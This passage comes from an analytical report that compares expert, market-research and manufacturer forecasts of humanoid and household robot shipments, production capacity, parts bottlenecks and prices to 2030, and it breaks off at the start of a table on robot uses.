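Forecasts for single tasks have been less erratic than forecasts for all tasks or all occupations. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for the 32 tasks in both rounds moved earlier by one year on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Over the same year, the expected date for machines to be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for automating every occupation moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two rounds, and they much more plausibly changed people's general mood about AI than brought the automation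 of every occupation about half a century closer.

### Who answers, and what they know about robots

AI Impacts draws its survey sample from six venues that cover machine learning and AI in general, so researchers who published only at the large robotics conferences were not invited. Most answers about laundry and wiring therefore come from people who work on data and software. They know how quickly learning methods improve but have less reason to know how often a gripper tears or a sensor drifts.

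Portfolio also reports that the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at these venues. The mix of respondents' backgrounds matters too, since those who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else. In the 2023 round, most groups responded at similar rates. This is some reassurance that the 10% who replied resemble the people invited, but it doesn't correct for roboticists who were never invited.

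The latest answers are also old. They were collected in December 2024, before general-purpose language models were controlling robot arms directly and before Physical Intelligence's robots had tidied unfamiliar homes. The 2042 date was 21 months old when AI Impacts published it.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a second panel of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), more often. It asks them which of several scenarios AI will most resemble in 2030. According to the institute's corrected wording, reproduced in a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert thinks that 23% of panellists will pick the "rapid" scenario. The institute had first reported the 23% as a probability, which is different. An average of 23% could mean that every expert is certain 23% of the panel will pick "rapid" and the rest something slower, in which case the chance of a majority for "rapid"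 is zero. It could also mean that the whole panel will agree, with a 23% chance of agreeing on "rapid". The scenario also describes AI progress as a whole, so the 23% can't be used even as a rough probability for household robots.

### Levine and Brooks

Individual roboticists have made more specific forecasts, and two of the best known seem to contradict each other. Sergey Levine, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that his median date for robots that can run a household entirely on their own was 2030. His forecast depends on a feedback loop. Robots first have to become good enough at some real jobs for companies to deploy them, and the experience they collect there makes them better at other jobs.

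Levine's median is close to Manifold's forecast and about two years earlier than the Metaculus median. His standard is higher than Manifold's, because running a household involves more than five chores. He knows more than almost anyone about how the current methods behave in unfamiliar homes, but his company raises money on the expectation that those methods will work.

Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory and a co-founder of iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is the best-documented sceptic. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, and he has scored them every January since without changing the original dates. For most, he gave the earliest year the event could happen, and sometimes also a year by which it would. He predicted that dexterous robot hands would become generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040. He also predicted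 that a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its stairs and clutter, would not be on sale as an expensive product before 2030 or as an affordable one before 2035.

A prediction that something will not happen before 2030 looks correct until then unless the thing happens sooner. Brooks's scorecard so far therefore shows that he was right to doubt quick progress, but not yet whether 2030 was too early or too late. His bolder September 2025 forecast puts the first deployment of profitable, minimally dexterous humanoids after September 2035. That is in the second half of his 2018 window for hands, although the two predictions concern different things. He bases the forecast mainly on the sense of touch, which today's training data hardly captures. Brooks also has a commercial interest, since he co-founded Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots.

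Levine and Brooks could both be right. Levine's forecast requires a machine that does the housework, and Physical Intelligence's robots fold clothes with two-fingered grippers on legless arms. Brooks's forecasts are about human-like hands and profitable humanoids. A wheeled robot with grippers that ran a household in 2030 would fulfill Levine's forecast without contradicting either of Brooks's. They disagree only about chores that a gripper can't manage, such as buttoning a child's coat, and about whether a robot that struggles with those chores can be said to run a household.

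The humanoid robots that insert connectors at CATL are the closest thing to a counterexample to Brooks's forecast. If they are as fast and reliable as the company claims, and cost less than the workers they replace, his date of 2035 was far too late, at least for one task on one production line.

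## Shipment forecasts and production targets checked against sales

Nobody will be able to score Levine's and Brooks's forecasts for years. Forecasts of humanoid shipments are easier to check, because several research firms publish new counts every few months. However, shipment forecasts only cover mass manufacture, and most humanoids sold so far are used for performances, teaching or collecting training data.

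### Forecasts for 2030

Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024), published in July 2024, forecast that 38,000 humanoids would ship in 2030. Three months later, ABI Research's *Humanoid Robot Market Value* (2024) forecast 182,000. In April 2026, IDC forecast more than 510,000, and by the end of September it had raised the figure to more than 750,000, according to ITHome's *IDC：今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近 2.5 万台同比增长 432.1%，中国独占 1.9 万台* (2026). TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports that Smart Analytics Global (SAG), a Californian research firm, expects 500,000. Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 for China alone, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again*.

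| Published | Forecaster | Shipments in 2030 | Yearly growth needed after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Omdia | 38,000 | none |
| October 2024 | ABI Research | 182,000 | 32% |
| April 2026 | IDC | over 510,000 | 71% |
| June 2026 | Morgan Stanley (China only) | 446,000 | 73% |
| August 2026 | SAG | 500,000 | 70% |
| September 2026 | IDC | over 750,000 | 88% |

The growth rates in the last column start from SAG's estimate of 60,000 shipments in 2026, except Morgan Stanley's, which starts from the bank's own estimate of 50,000 for China.

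Omdia's 2024 forecast was far too low. Counterpoint Research, another market research firm, counted over 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of 2026, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Shipments reached Omdia's figure for 2030 about four years early. Omdia had also expected shipments to pass 10,000 by 2027, but its own count for 2025 was already about 13,000, according to TechNode (2026).

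The comparison is slightly inexact because Omdia's 2024 release described humanoids as two-legged, while today's counts include robots on wheels. According to IT Brief Australia, IDC's figures show that two-legged models brought in 66.3% of humanoid revenue in 2025, so other models brought in about a third. Removing a third of the 16,000 robots that Counterpoint counted in the third quarter of 2026 still leaves a rate of about 43,000 a year.

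ABI's near-term forecast was even worse. ABI expected 1,000 shipments in 2025, about a thirteenth of Omdia's count. Its 2030 figure could still be about right, because shipments would have to grow by only 32% a year from here to reach it.

Omdia's error was mostly in the starting level. Its 2024 forecast assumed growth of 83% a year from a base of about 1,000 robots, slightly below the rate of nearly 95% that IDC used in April 2026. Shipments then grew about sixfold in 2025 alone, by IDC's count. Applying Omdia's old growth rate to its own count for 2025 gives about 270,000 robots in 2030, seven times what it had published. Forecasts for 2030 are therefore very sensitive to the latest sales count, and when a firm raises its forecast after a good half-year, the increase mostly reflects sales already reported.

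IDC's increase of about 50% in five months is partly an example of this, but IDC also attributed it to manufacturers expanding their capacity, buyers finding more uses, and Chinese companies starting to sell small, cheap humanoids to consumers online. ITHome describes these consumer robots as being for children's education and companionship, so some of the extra 240,000 robots in IDC's forecast may be closer to toys than to household helpers.

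Morgan Stanley has raised its forecast for 2026 alone by even more. In January 2026 the bank expected China's humanoid shipments for the year to be 14,000. It later doubled that to 28,000, and in June it raised the forecast to 50,000, about 3.6 times the January figure. The June forecast may still be too high. IDC counted just over 19,000 humanoids sold in China in the first half of 2026, so reaching 50,000 would take about 31,000 more in the second half. If the bank also counts Chinese makers' exports, the remainder is about 26,000.

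### Forecasters who expect slower growth

Interact Analysis, an industrial automation research firm, is much more cautious. Its *Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035* (2026) forecasts that shipments will not pass 700,000 until 2035 and that the commercial turning point will come in 2032. If shipments grew at a constant rate from 50,000 in 2026 to 700,000 in 2035, they would reach about 160,000 in 2030, less than a quarter of IDC's September forecast. A turning point in 2032 suggests an even lower number. Interact Analysis expects global spending on humanoids to be about $15 billion in 2035, the same amount Morgan Stanley expects for China in 2030.

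The two firms disagree mainly about when humanoids will pay for themselves. Interact Analysis attributes present demand to small-scale deployments, subsidies and strategic partnerships. Its forecast depends on robots doing tasks reliably without help, clearer regulation and acceptable efficiency. If those conditions are met late, growth until then would have to come from sales to laboratories, entertainers and data-collection centres, and the firm expects research and entertainment to grow only moderately once those markets mature. IDC expects industrial and service buyers to become the main source of growth sooner.

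In a newer forecast, Omdia expects shipments to grow from 13,000 in 2025 to 2.6 million in 2035, or about 70% a year, according to Koetsier's *Top 10 Humanoid Robot Companies By Shipments Revealed*. If that rate held constant, shipments would reach roughly 184,000 in 2030 and a million in 2033, which fits Omdia's statement in Fortune (2026) that they could pass a million a year by the early 2030s. The same rate gives only 22,000 for 2026, and companies had shipped that many by the middle of the year. So Omdia will probably have to raise the early part of its forecast again, even if it is right about 2035.

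### Why the counts for 2026 differ

The research firms SAG, IDC and Counterpoint Research (2026) counted worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026 and got totals between about 19,000 and 25,000. TechRepublic reported SAG's figures, ITHome reported IDC's total, and Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026) reported IDC's figures for each maker.

| Count for January to June 2026 | Total | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers |
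|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAG | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | about 4,800 |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 | about 5,300 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | 8,600 | 5,000 | about 11,400 |

IDC has the highest total even though it credits AgiBot and Unitree, the two largest makers, with fewer robots than Counterpoint does, so its extra robots all come from smaller companies. Yeniçağ lists ten makers from IDC's ranking. The first nine shipped about 17,300 robots and Figure, in last place, shipped a few dozen, which leaves some 7,700 from companies outside the list. The list probably omits some larger sellers, possibly including Noetix, which shipped over 1,000 humanoids in 2025 according to a Chinese industry alliance whose figures CNMRA reproduced. It's just possible that there are no such omissions, because China had more than 140 robot makers in 2025 and each of the others could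 have shipped about as many as Figure did.

The best-known dispute about counting is whether robots on wheels are humanoids. Unitree has objected for months to counting machines like AgiBot's G series, which has a human-like torso on a wheeled base, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). Unitree says it has built 18,000 two-legged robots in total, and it would probably lead the ranking if only two-legged robots counted. Wheeled models explain little of the gap between IDC and Counterpoint, because both firms count them. They will matter more for the forecasts. In April, IDC expected shipments of wheeled humanoids to grow by about 120% a year to 2030, against 95% for the whole market. At those rates, the wheeled share would nearly double between 2025 and 2030.

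Humanoid counts also depend on which sizes they include. Roland Berger's *Humanoid Robots 2026* distinguishes entry-level robots, which are 120 to 140 cm tall and weigh 30 to 40 kg, from advanced ones, which are 165 to 180 cm tall and weigh 65 to 80 kg. IDC credited AgiBot, the market leader, with about 5,200 humanoids in 2025, but only 1,300 were full-size (CGTN, 2026), so counting only full-size robots would have cut its total by three-quarters.

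The mix of sizes also distorts the price trend. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the average price fell from about $37,000 in the first half of 2025 to just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026. But IDC's totals for the whole of 2025 were about 18,000 robots and $440 million, which implies an average of about $20,000 in the second half of that year. Unless IDC has since revised its older figures, the average price fell by almost half and then rose by about half. Manufacturing costs are unlikely to have changed that much, so the mix of large and small robots probably explains most of the swing.

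Firms also differ on what counts as a shipment. Morgan Stanley counts only sales to outside customers, excluding prototypes, pre-order trials and robots that a company builds for itself. Mreža's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted 16,000 "installations" in 2025 and gave Tesla almost 5% of them. That is about 800 robots, though Tesla had none on sale at the time. IDC described Tesla's humanoid as still in internal testing that year, and Omdia put Tesla's shipments at a few hundred or fewer.

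Different methods can produce very different figures for a single company. For Leju Robotics, a maker in Shenzhen, Omdia's 2025 figure was between 150 and 500 robots, judging by the range in Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026). Counterpoint's 5% share comes to about 800, and the China Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance gave more than 2,000.

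Chinese industry bodies generally count more robots than the research firms do. The alliance says Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000 in the first half of 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Another industry group put the number above 40,000, according to World Journal's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量* (2026). The highest estimate is about twice the lowest. Industry groups have an interest in a large total, but their counts could still be right, since they may include small makers and small robots that the research firms miss.

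This uncertainty is tolerable for forecasting 2030. If shipments grow by 88% a year, a count that is wrong by a factor of two shifts any milestone by only about 13 months, and the forecasts themselves differ by a factor of four.

### The growth needed to reach 750,000

Going from 60,000 robots in 2026 to 750,000 in 2030 means multiplying shipments by 12.5 in four years, or growing by 88% a year. At that rate, the yearly totals would be roughly 60,000, 113,000, 212,000, 399,000 and 750,000, or about 1.5 million humanoids over the five years. The starting point may be a little high. Counterpoint counted over 16,000 shipments in the third quarter, and if the fourth quarter matched it, 2026 would end at about 54,000 and the required growth would be 93% a year. Reaching SAG's figure of 60,000 would take an even stronger second half, because SAG had counted only 19,100 shipments by the end of June,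 leaving another 41,000 to go.

Growth of 88% is much slower than IDC's figure of 508% for 2025 or Counterpoint's projection of 210% for 2026, but it would start from a much larger base. In the last year of IDC's forecast, manufacturers would have to make about 350,000 more robots than the year before, and that increase alone is six times their projected shipments for 2026. Even with enough buyers, factories and parts suppliers might not be able to expand that quickly.

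US trade rules may slow sales a little. The United States now generally refuses the radio approval that new foreign-made advanced robots need for import or sale there, according to TechRepublic, although models already approved are unaffected. The Chinese alliance estimated that Chinese makers exported about 30% of their humanoids in 2025 and that 30% of those exports went to North America. North America therefore bought about 9% of their output, so any lost US sales would be small next to the growth the forecasts assume.

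Even IDC's raised forecast is hard to reconcile with the Metaculus forecast that companies will sell 3.47 million humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031. IDC's path gives about 1.5 million humanoids of every kind, less than half that number. To reach 3.47 million, total humanoid shipments would have to grow by about 142% a year from 60,000 and pass two million in 2030, and every robot would have to go to a home.

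Analysts who discuss homes expect far less. SAG does not expect general-purpose household humanoids to reach a meaningful mass market within five years, and Interact Analysis calls household use a longer-term opportunity because homes are complex and make safety hard to ensure. The Metaculus figure is very probably too high. Counting the small companion robots that IDC has begun to track could narrow the gap somewhat, but telling children stories is not a domestic task in the ordinary sense.

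The Manifold question about 100,000 humanoids in use by 2030 looks much more likely to resolve yes. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* counted 16,000 installations that year and forecast a cumulative total above 100,000 by 2027. Adding the first nine months of 2026 brings the total to about 54,000. At the third-quarter rate, it would pass 100,000 around the middle of 2027, more than two years before the Manifold deadline. The remaining doubt is how many of those robots will still be in use, since some early ones will have broken or gone into storage.

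### What manufacturers promised and delivered

Companies' own targets have been less accurate than the analysts' forecasts, and have erred by being too high rather than too low. Tesla's was among the furthest off. In January 2025 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla planned internally to build about 10,000 Optimus robots that year, though he doubted it would reach the full number. The highest published count for 2025 is Counterpoint's, at about 800. Tesla then planned to start mass production of a third-generation Optimus in 2026, but Musk has since postponed the start.

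The table compares the targets with the counts. The nine-month figures for the Chinese makers are approximate because they combine Counterpoint's first-half numbers with its third-quarter market shares.

| Maker | Target and when it was current | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 40,000 to 50,000 in 2026 (July 2026) | about 14,300 in nine months |
| Unitree | 10,000 to 20,000 in 2026 (November 2026) | about 11,200 in nine months |
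| UBTECH | 5,000 of its Walker S robots in 2026 (August 2026) | about 4,100 of all models in nine months |
| Tesla | about 10,000 built in 2025 (January 2025) | at most about 800 in 2025, none on sale |
| Figure | a production line for up to 12,000 a year (March 2025) | at most 500 in 2025, dozens in the first half of 2026 |
| 1X | up to 10,000 for one investor's companies, 2026 to 2030 (December 2025) | no large-scale shipments by mid-2026 |
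| Hyundai with Boston Dynamics | capacity for 30,000 a year by 2028 (January 2026) | no large-scale shipments by mid-2026 |

AgiBot, the market leader, will almost certainly miss its target by a wide margin. In July 2026 it expected to ship a total of 40,000 to 50,000 robots for the year, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). By Counterpoint's count, it shipped about 4,600 in the third quarter, slightly below its quarterly average for the first half, and would have to ship more than 25,000 in the fourth to reach the bottom of that range. Even if Counterpoint missed half of AgiBot's robots, the company shipped fewer than 29,000 by the end of September. The target may include machines that are not humanoids, in which case it can't be compared with these counts.

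By Counterpoint's count, Unitree had reached the low end of its 2026 target by the end of September. UDN's *陸人形機器人加速商業落地 整機出口將翻倍增長* reported that target as 10,000 to 20,000 humanoids, a wide range that makes it easier to meet. IDC's count for Unitree in the first half was about 2,000 lower than Counterpoint's, and subtracting that difference would put the company back below 10,000. Unitree also says it has built 18,000 two-legged robots, while Counterpoint's market shares imply that it shipped about 11,300 humanoids between January 2025 and June 2026. Robots from earlier years and robots built but not yet delivered could both be part of the difference, which is a reason to treat production announcements and shipments as separate numbers.

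UBTECH raised its 2026 guidance for the Walker S, its industrial robot, from 2,000–3,000 units to 5,000. UDN reports that the company plans to deliver more than 10,000 industrial humanoids across 2026 and 2027. Its total shipments then jumped from about 1,000 in the first half of 2026 to about 3,200 in the third quarter alone. Counterpoint credits much of the jump to a new line of lifelike robots for reception desks and exhibitions, which don't count towards the Walker S target. UBTECH had therefore probably delivered well under 4,100 Walker S robots by the end of September, and would need a very strong fourth quarter to reach 5,000.

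American makers have shipped far fewer robots. Omdia estimated that Figure shipped 150 to 500 in 2025, while IDC estimated that Figure, Agility Robotics and Apptronik each shipped tens. Figure's 12,000 is the capacity of a production line, which can exceed orders. Koetsier attributes the low numbers mainly to American companies putting capability and autonomy ahead of volume. That may be true, but Tesla did plan for volume in 2025 and missed its target by more than 90%.

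Hyundai's and 1X's promises are not due yet. Boston Dynamics, which Hyundai owns, and 1X were both still developing their products in mid-2026, according to IDC figures in Yeniçağ. Hyundai has until 2028 to build its capacity. The 1X figure is the maximum it may supply over five years to businesses owned by the investment firm EQT, so 1X could deliver only a few hundred robots and still keep its promise.

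### Who buys the forecasts

Most of these forecasts are free excerpts from research that the firms sell. IDC's customers include robot makers, integrators and companies considering a purchase, which it advises on when and how to enter the market. IDC sells the definitions behind its humanoid count in a separate 16-page document that costs $7,500, so readers of the free figures can't easily check which robots it counts as humanoids. Counterpoint advises smartphone makers, chipmakers and large technology companies, several of which sell robot components or build robots themselves. ABI charges for the data behind its forecast, and Interact Analysis sells its market reports to suppliers of automation equipment.

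Morgan Stanley's forecast comes from an equity analyst's note written for investors in the companies that would make or supply the robots. UBTECH and Unitree are both publicly traded, Unitree since its 2026 listing in Shanghai, so their targets also reach investors deciding whether to buy or hold their shares.

Market research firms have some reason to describe a market as large and growing, because companies have less need for reports on markets they expect to grow little. The 2024 forecasts don't show this bias, since Omdia and ABI were both far too low. The incentive may instead affect how firms describe what the robots will do. According to Mreža, Counterpoint forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would account for 72% of humanoid installations in 2027. By Counterpoint's count, manufacturing and warehousing together accounted for about 18% of shipments in the first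 half of 2026, and the firm has since said that most of those deployments are still proofs of concept.

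## How fast humanoid production could grow

Sales forecasts depend on both how many humanoids people will want and how many factories can make. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) study only production. They suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, making demand almost unlimited, and ask how quickly output could catch up. They assume that people run the factories, and they leave out the possibility that robots help build more robots.

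### Epoch AI's estimate

The study starts from the output of five kinds of robot.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

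If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, factories would make about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. In their scenario, the pace slows to one doubling every nine months by the end of 2027, when output reaches about 200,000 a year and demand jumps. IDC's forecast of 750,000 shipments in 2030 implies roughly 155,000 a year at the same date, so their starting point is a little optimistic.

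To estimate growth after the jump, they looked at six cases in which a war suddenly raised demand for a product.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
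| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière use a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2, which leaves out the largest and smallest cases. Output that doubles every nine months grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed-up raises that to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. Three years of such growth would increase production from 200,000 humanoids a year to roughly 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

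The top of this range is doubtful, because nothing in the table grew more than 4.65-fold a year, even in wartime. US tank production was the only case already growing as fast as humanoid production, and it reached about 4.5-fold a year. Robots that could replace manual workers might attract more money than any wartime order, but a peacetime government is unlikely to order car makers to switch products.

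Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new factory would take 6 to 9 months in China with unlimited funding and at least two years in most Western countries, while converting an existing car plant would take 6 to 10 months. They estimate the floor space needed from Agility Robotics' plant, which makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year in 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000. If the plant reaches 60% of its target, making a million humanoids a year at the same density would take about 11 million square feet, or roughly two factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. The assumed output per square foot is 12 to 40 times the plant's present level, but close to that of a car factory.

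After allowing for delays in building factories and making parts, Denain and Rivière call a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable. Production would have to multiply by 2.0 to 2.5 each year from the end of 2027. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if parts makers expand aggressively, which would require multiplying production by 2.9 to 3.7 each year. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. The 1.5 to 3 million range is no faster than the trend they assume before the jump, since doubling every nine months for another three years would give 3.2 million. In that range, the extra demand only offsets the delays.

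### Parts that limit output

McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, published in April 2026, estimates that the parts for a typical humanoid cost $30,000 to $150,000. Actuators account for 40 to 60% of this, sensors for 10 to 20%, computers for 10 to 15%, and the frame and the battery for 5 to 10% each. Companies usually cite a target of under $20,000 for the mass market.

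The table below gives Denain and Rivière's estimates of how many humanoids a year the current world output of each part could supply if all of it went to humanoids. The last column mostly follows McKinsey.

| Part | Humanoids a year | Overlap with other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | Factory machinery |
| Strain-wave reducers | 1 million | Little, with few makers |
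| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | Very little |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | Little, with few makers |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | Electric cars, factory automation |
| Batteries, cameras, ordinary bearings | many millions | Cars, phones, drones |

Reducers are the tightest constraint. A reducer is a gearbox that lowers a motor's speed to increase the turning force at a joint, and a humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and the humanoid in Epoch's parts list needs six, which limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. IDC's forecast for 2030 is 1.5 times that limit, so reducer makers would have to expand even without a large improvement in what robots can do. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, in line with existing expansion plans.

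McKinsey is more worried about strain-wave reducers, the compact type used in wrists and other tight joints, because it looks at how hard it is to add capacity. These reducers need special tooling and long quality checks. Denain and Rivière instead divide current output by the number each robot needs. The German car supplier Schaeffler plans to make strain-wave reducers at scale from 2027, according to Humanoid.guide's *Schaeffler targets 2027 for humanoid gearbox production*. If other car suppliers follow, McKinsey's concern may fade before 2030.

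Roller screws turn a motor's rotation into a straight push, which some humanoids use to move their legs. *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain* (Bezold, Moehlenkamp et al., 2026), a study by the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA and the consultancy P3, reports that few companies make them and that a shortage of high-precision grinding machines limits expansion. China depends on foreign suppliers for such parts, importing about 90% of its ball screws (a more common type) and 70% of its precision actuators, according to a US congressional commission cited by the newsletter The Body Problem.

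Electric motors are easy to source because car makers buy so many, but the strongest ones contain rare-earth magnets, and McKinsey puts China's share of magnet processing at 90%. Sharing a part with the car industry therefore helps robot makers only if the car industry's supply is secure. In October 2026, Musk still listed limits on magnets from China among the unsolved problems of Optimus, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT.

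Hands could lower all of these limits. Epoch's parts list is for a cheap to mid-range robot without very dexterous hands. By McKinsey's count, Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and 50 more in its hands. Denain and Rivière estimate that hands this complex could triple the number of reducers per robot. If the extra demand fell on the scarcest types of reducer, today's limit would drop from 500,000 humanoids to about 170,000. Hands are also the most expensive part in Bezold and colleagues' cost model, with the best five-fingered hands costing more than $70,000. One Chinese hand costs only 6,666 yuan (under $1,000), but Bezold and colleagues say that low-cost hands usually wear out too soon for industrial work.

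Batteries barely limit how many robots can be built, but current humanoids run for about two to four hours per charge, so a robot may need several charges to cover a working day.

All these limits are rough. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it nearly impossible to estimate demand for robot parts, because robots have no standard parts list and supply chain data are poor.

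### Prices and costs

IDC's average price fell 20% over the year, from about $37,000 to $29,600. If the whole drop came from learning by doing, meaning that makers become more efficient as they produce more, the learning was slow. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd uses a cost reduction of 20% for every doubling of output, as in solar energy, and cites estimates of 5 to 40% for other industries. IDC's shipments grew 5.3-fold, or about 2.4 doublings, so at Todd's rate the price should have fallen by about 42%. It actually fell by about 9% per doubling.

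Even this figure may not measure learning, because the average price also depends on the mix of large and small robots sold. Gasgoo's *Humanoid Robots* reports that Unitree's average price fell from nearly 600,000 yuan in 2023 to 260,000 in 2024 and 166,400 (roughly $24,000) in 2025. Its full-size H1 cost 650,000 yuan at launch in 2023, while the G1, which is about 1.3 metres tall, started at 99,000 a year later. At those prices, selling three H1s for every seven G1s would give an average of about 264,000 yuan, so the change of models could explain nearly all of the fall in 2024. In 2025, Unitree added the even smaller R1, which started at 29,900 yuan, and also cut prices to protect its market share.

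Leju Robotics offers a better test because it reported prices for a single full-size series. The price fell about 26%, from 414,000 yuan in 2024 to 308,000 in 2025. Leju attributes the drop mainly to Chinese-made parts, a simpler structure and cooperation with suppliers. Dong Kai, an official at a Chinese government research institute, told Gasgoo that the cost of joint modules had fallen by 30 to 40%, but that output was still too low for rapid savings from scale. Costs are falling, but much of the saving seems to come from switching to cheaper suppliers, which a company can do only once.

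Price can also be far above cost. Morgan Stanley put Unitree's average humanoid price at about $25,000 and its gross margin at roughly 60%, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). This implies a production cost near $10,000, a third of McKinsey's minimum for parts alone. This estimate is rough because the margin also covers Unitree's four-legged robots, as TrendForce's *China's Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* (2026) explains. With a margin that wide, Unitree could cut prices further even if manufacturing doesn't improve.

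The average price also depends heavily on who is counting. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan counted 36,000 humanoids sold for $540 million in the first half of 2026, or $15,000 each, according to World Journal's *中國人形機器人上半年出貨逾1.9萬台 占全球78%*. IDC counted 11,000 fewer robots but $200 million more revenue. Adding small, cheap robots to IDC's count would raise both its unit total and its revenue, so the firms must also measure revenue differently.

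The average price of a humanoid robot has fallen faster than forecast. The research firm IDTechEx expected it to drop from $114,700 in 2024 to $37,000 by 2030, according to Humanoid.guide's *IDTechEx forecasts humanoid robot costs will fall sharply by 2030*, but IDC's average was already below $37,000 in 2026. However, a buyer who wants a full-size robot with durable hands still pays closer to the older averages.

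### A million humanoids a year by 2030

If demand jumped at the end of 2027, factories could probably make a million humanoids in 2030. Steady growth from 200,000 a year to 1.5 million, the low end of what Denain and Rivière consider achievable, would produce about 1.1 million robots that year. The total would be lower if most of the growth came late, as they expect. A jump one year later would leave very little time, because a new Chinese factory would open in the second half of 2029 and a new Western one at the end of 2030 or later. Without a jump, output would have to grow faster than even IDC forecasts to reach a million.

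Building a million humanoids with dexterous hands would be much harder. If such hands cut the number of humanoids that today's reducer output could supply to 170,000, makers would need about six times that output, and more if other industries kept buying their share. Denain and Rivière expect output to grow fourfold without a jump in demand, which would not be enough. But they think it could plausibly grow 10- to 30-fold with such a jump, so hands would be more likely to delay mass production than prevent it.

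Tesla is the most direct test of how quickly a factory can ramp up. It built its first production-quality Optimus robots in Fremont, California, in October 2026, on a line designed to make a million a year. Clearing out the old car lines took 46 days, but engineers still have to sort out about 10,000 parts and production details. Musk expects it to take at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week, and Tesla Mag's *Optimus* notes that Tesla has not disclosed how many it has made. As with Figure's production line, capacity is a poor guide to output. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reported that Agility's factory could build over 10,000 robots a year when the company expected to ship only "hundreds" in 2025. At the time, Tesla planned to make at least 50,000 Optimus robots in 2026.

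### Production and the ability to do chores

Epoch's estimate is not evidence that humanoids will be able to do chores, because Denain and Rivière assume capable robots from the start. Price cuts are only weak evidence, since the cheapest humanoids are the least capable. The Bumi, from the Chinese company Noetix, costs 9,998 yuan, but at 94 cm tall and 12 kg it couldn't do much housework. Bezold and colleagues found that low-cost motors and reducers are good enough for a demonstration robot but not for real work, and that high-quality ones can cost up to ten times as much.

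Large-scale production could still help indirectly, by giving developers more robots to learn from. Tesla is building an "Optimus Academy" where robots will practise tasks and generate training data, according to iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana*. The benefit depends on how much data a household robot needs and whether practice in a Tesla building prepares it for work in people's homes.

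A shortage of parts is also unlikely to delay household robots. A robot on a wheeled base with simple grippers has no knees, ankles or fingers, so it needs far fewer reducers than a humanoid and probably no roller screws. Existing factories could easily make the small fleet that might be enough to resolve Manifold's household-robot question.

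## Where the humanoids sold so far are used

Only a small minority of the humanoids sold so far work in factories and warehouses. According to CGTN, IDC ranked entertainment and commercial performances first among the uses of the robots shipped in 2025, followed by research and education, then data collection, with warehousing last.

The mix of uses matters for the 2030 forecasts because forecasters expect the main buyers to change. Counterpoint Research expects service and industrial customers to become the main source of growth within five years. The table compares the published breakdowns. The IDC figures for 2025 come from IDC (2026), those for 2026 from Koetsier, and SAG's from TechRepublic.

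| Who counted | Period | Shows, research, education and data collection | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
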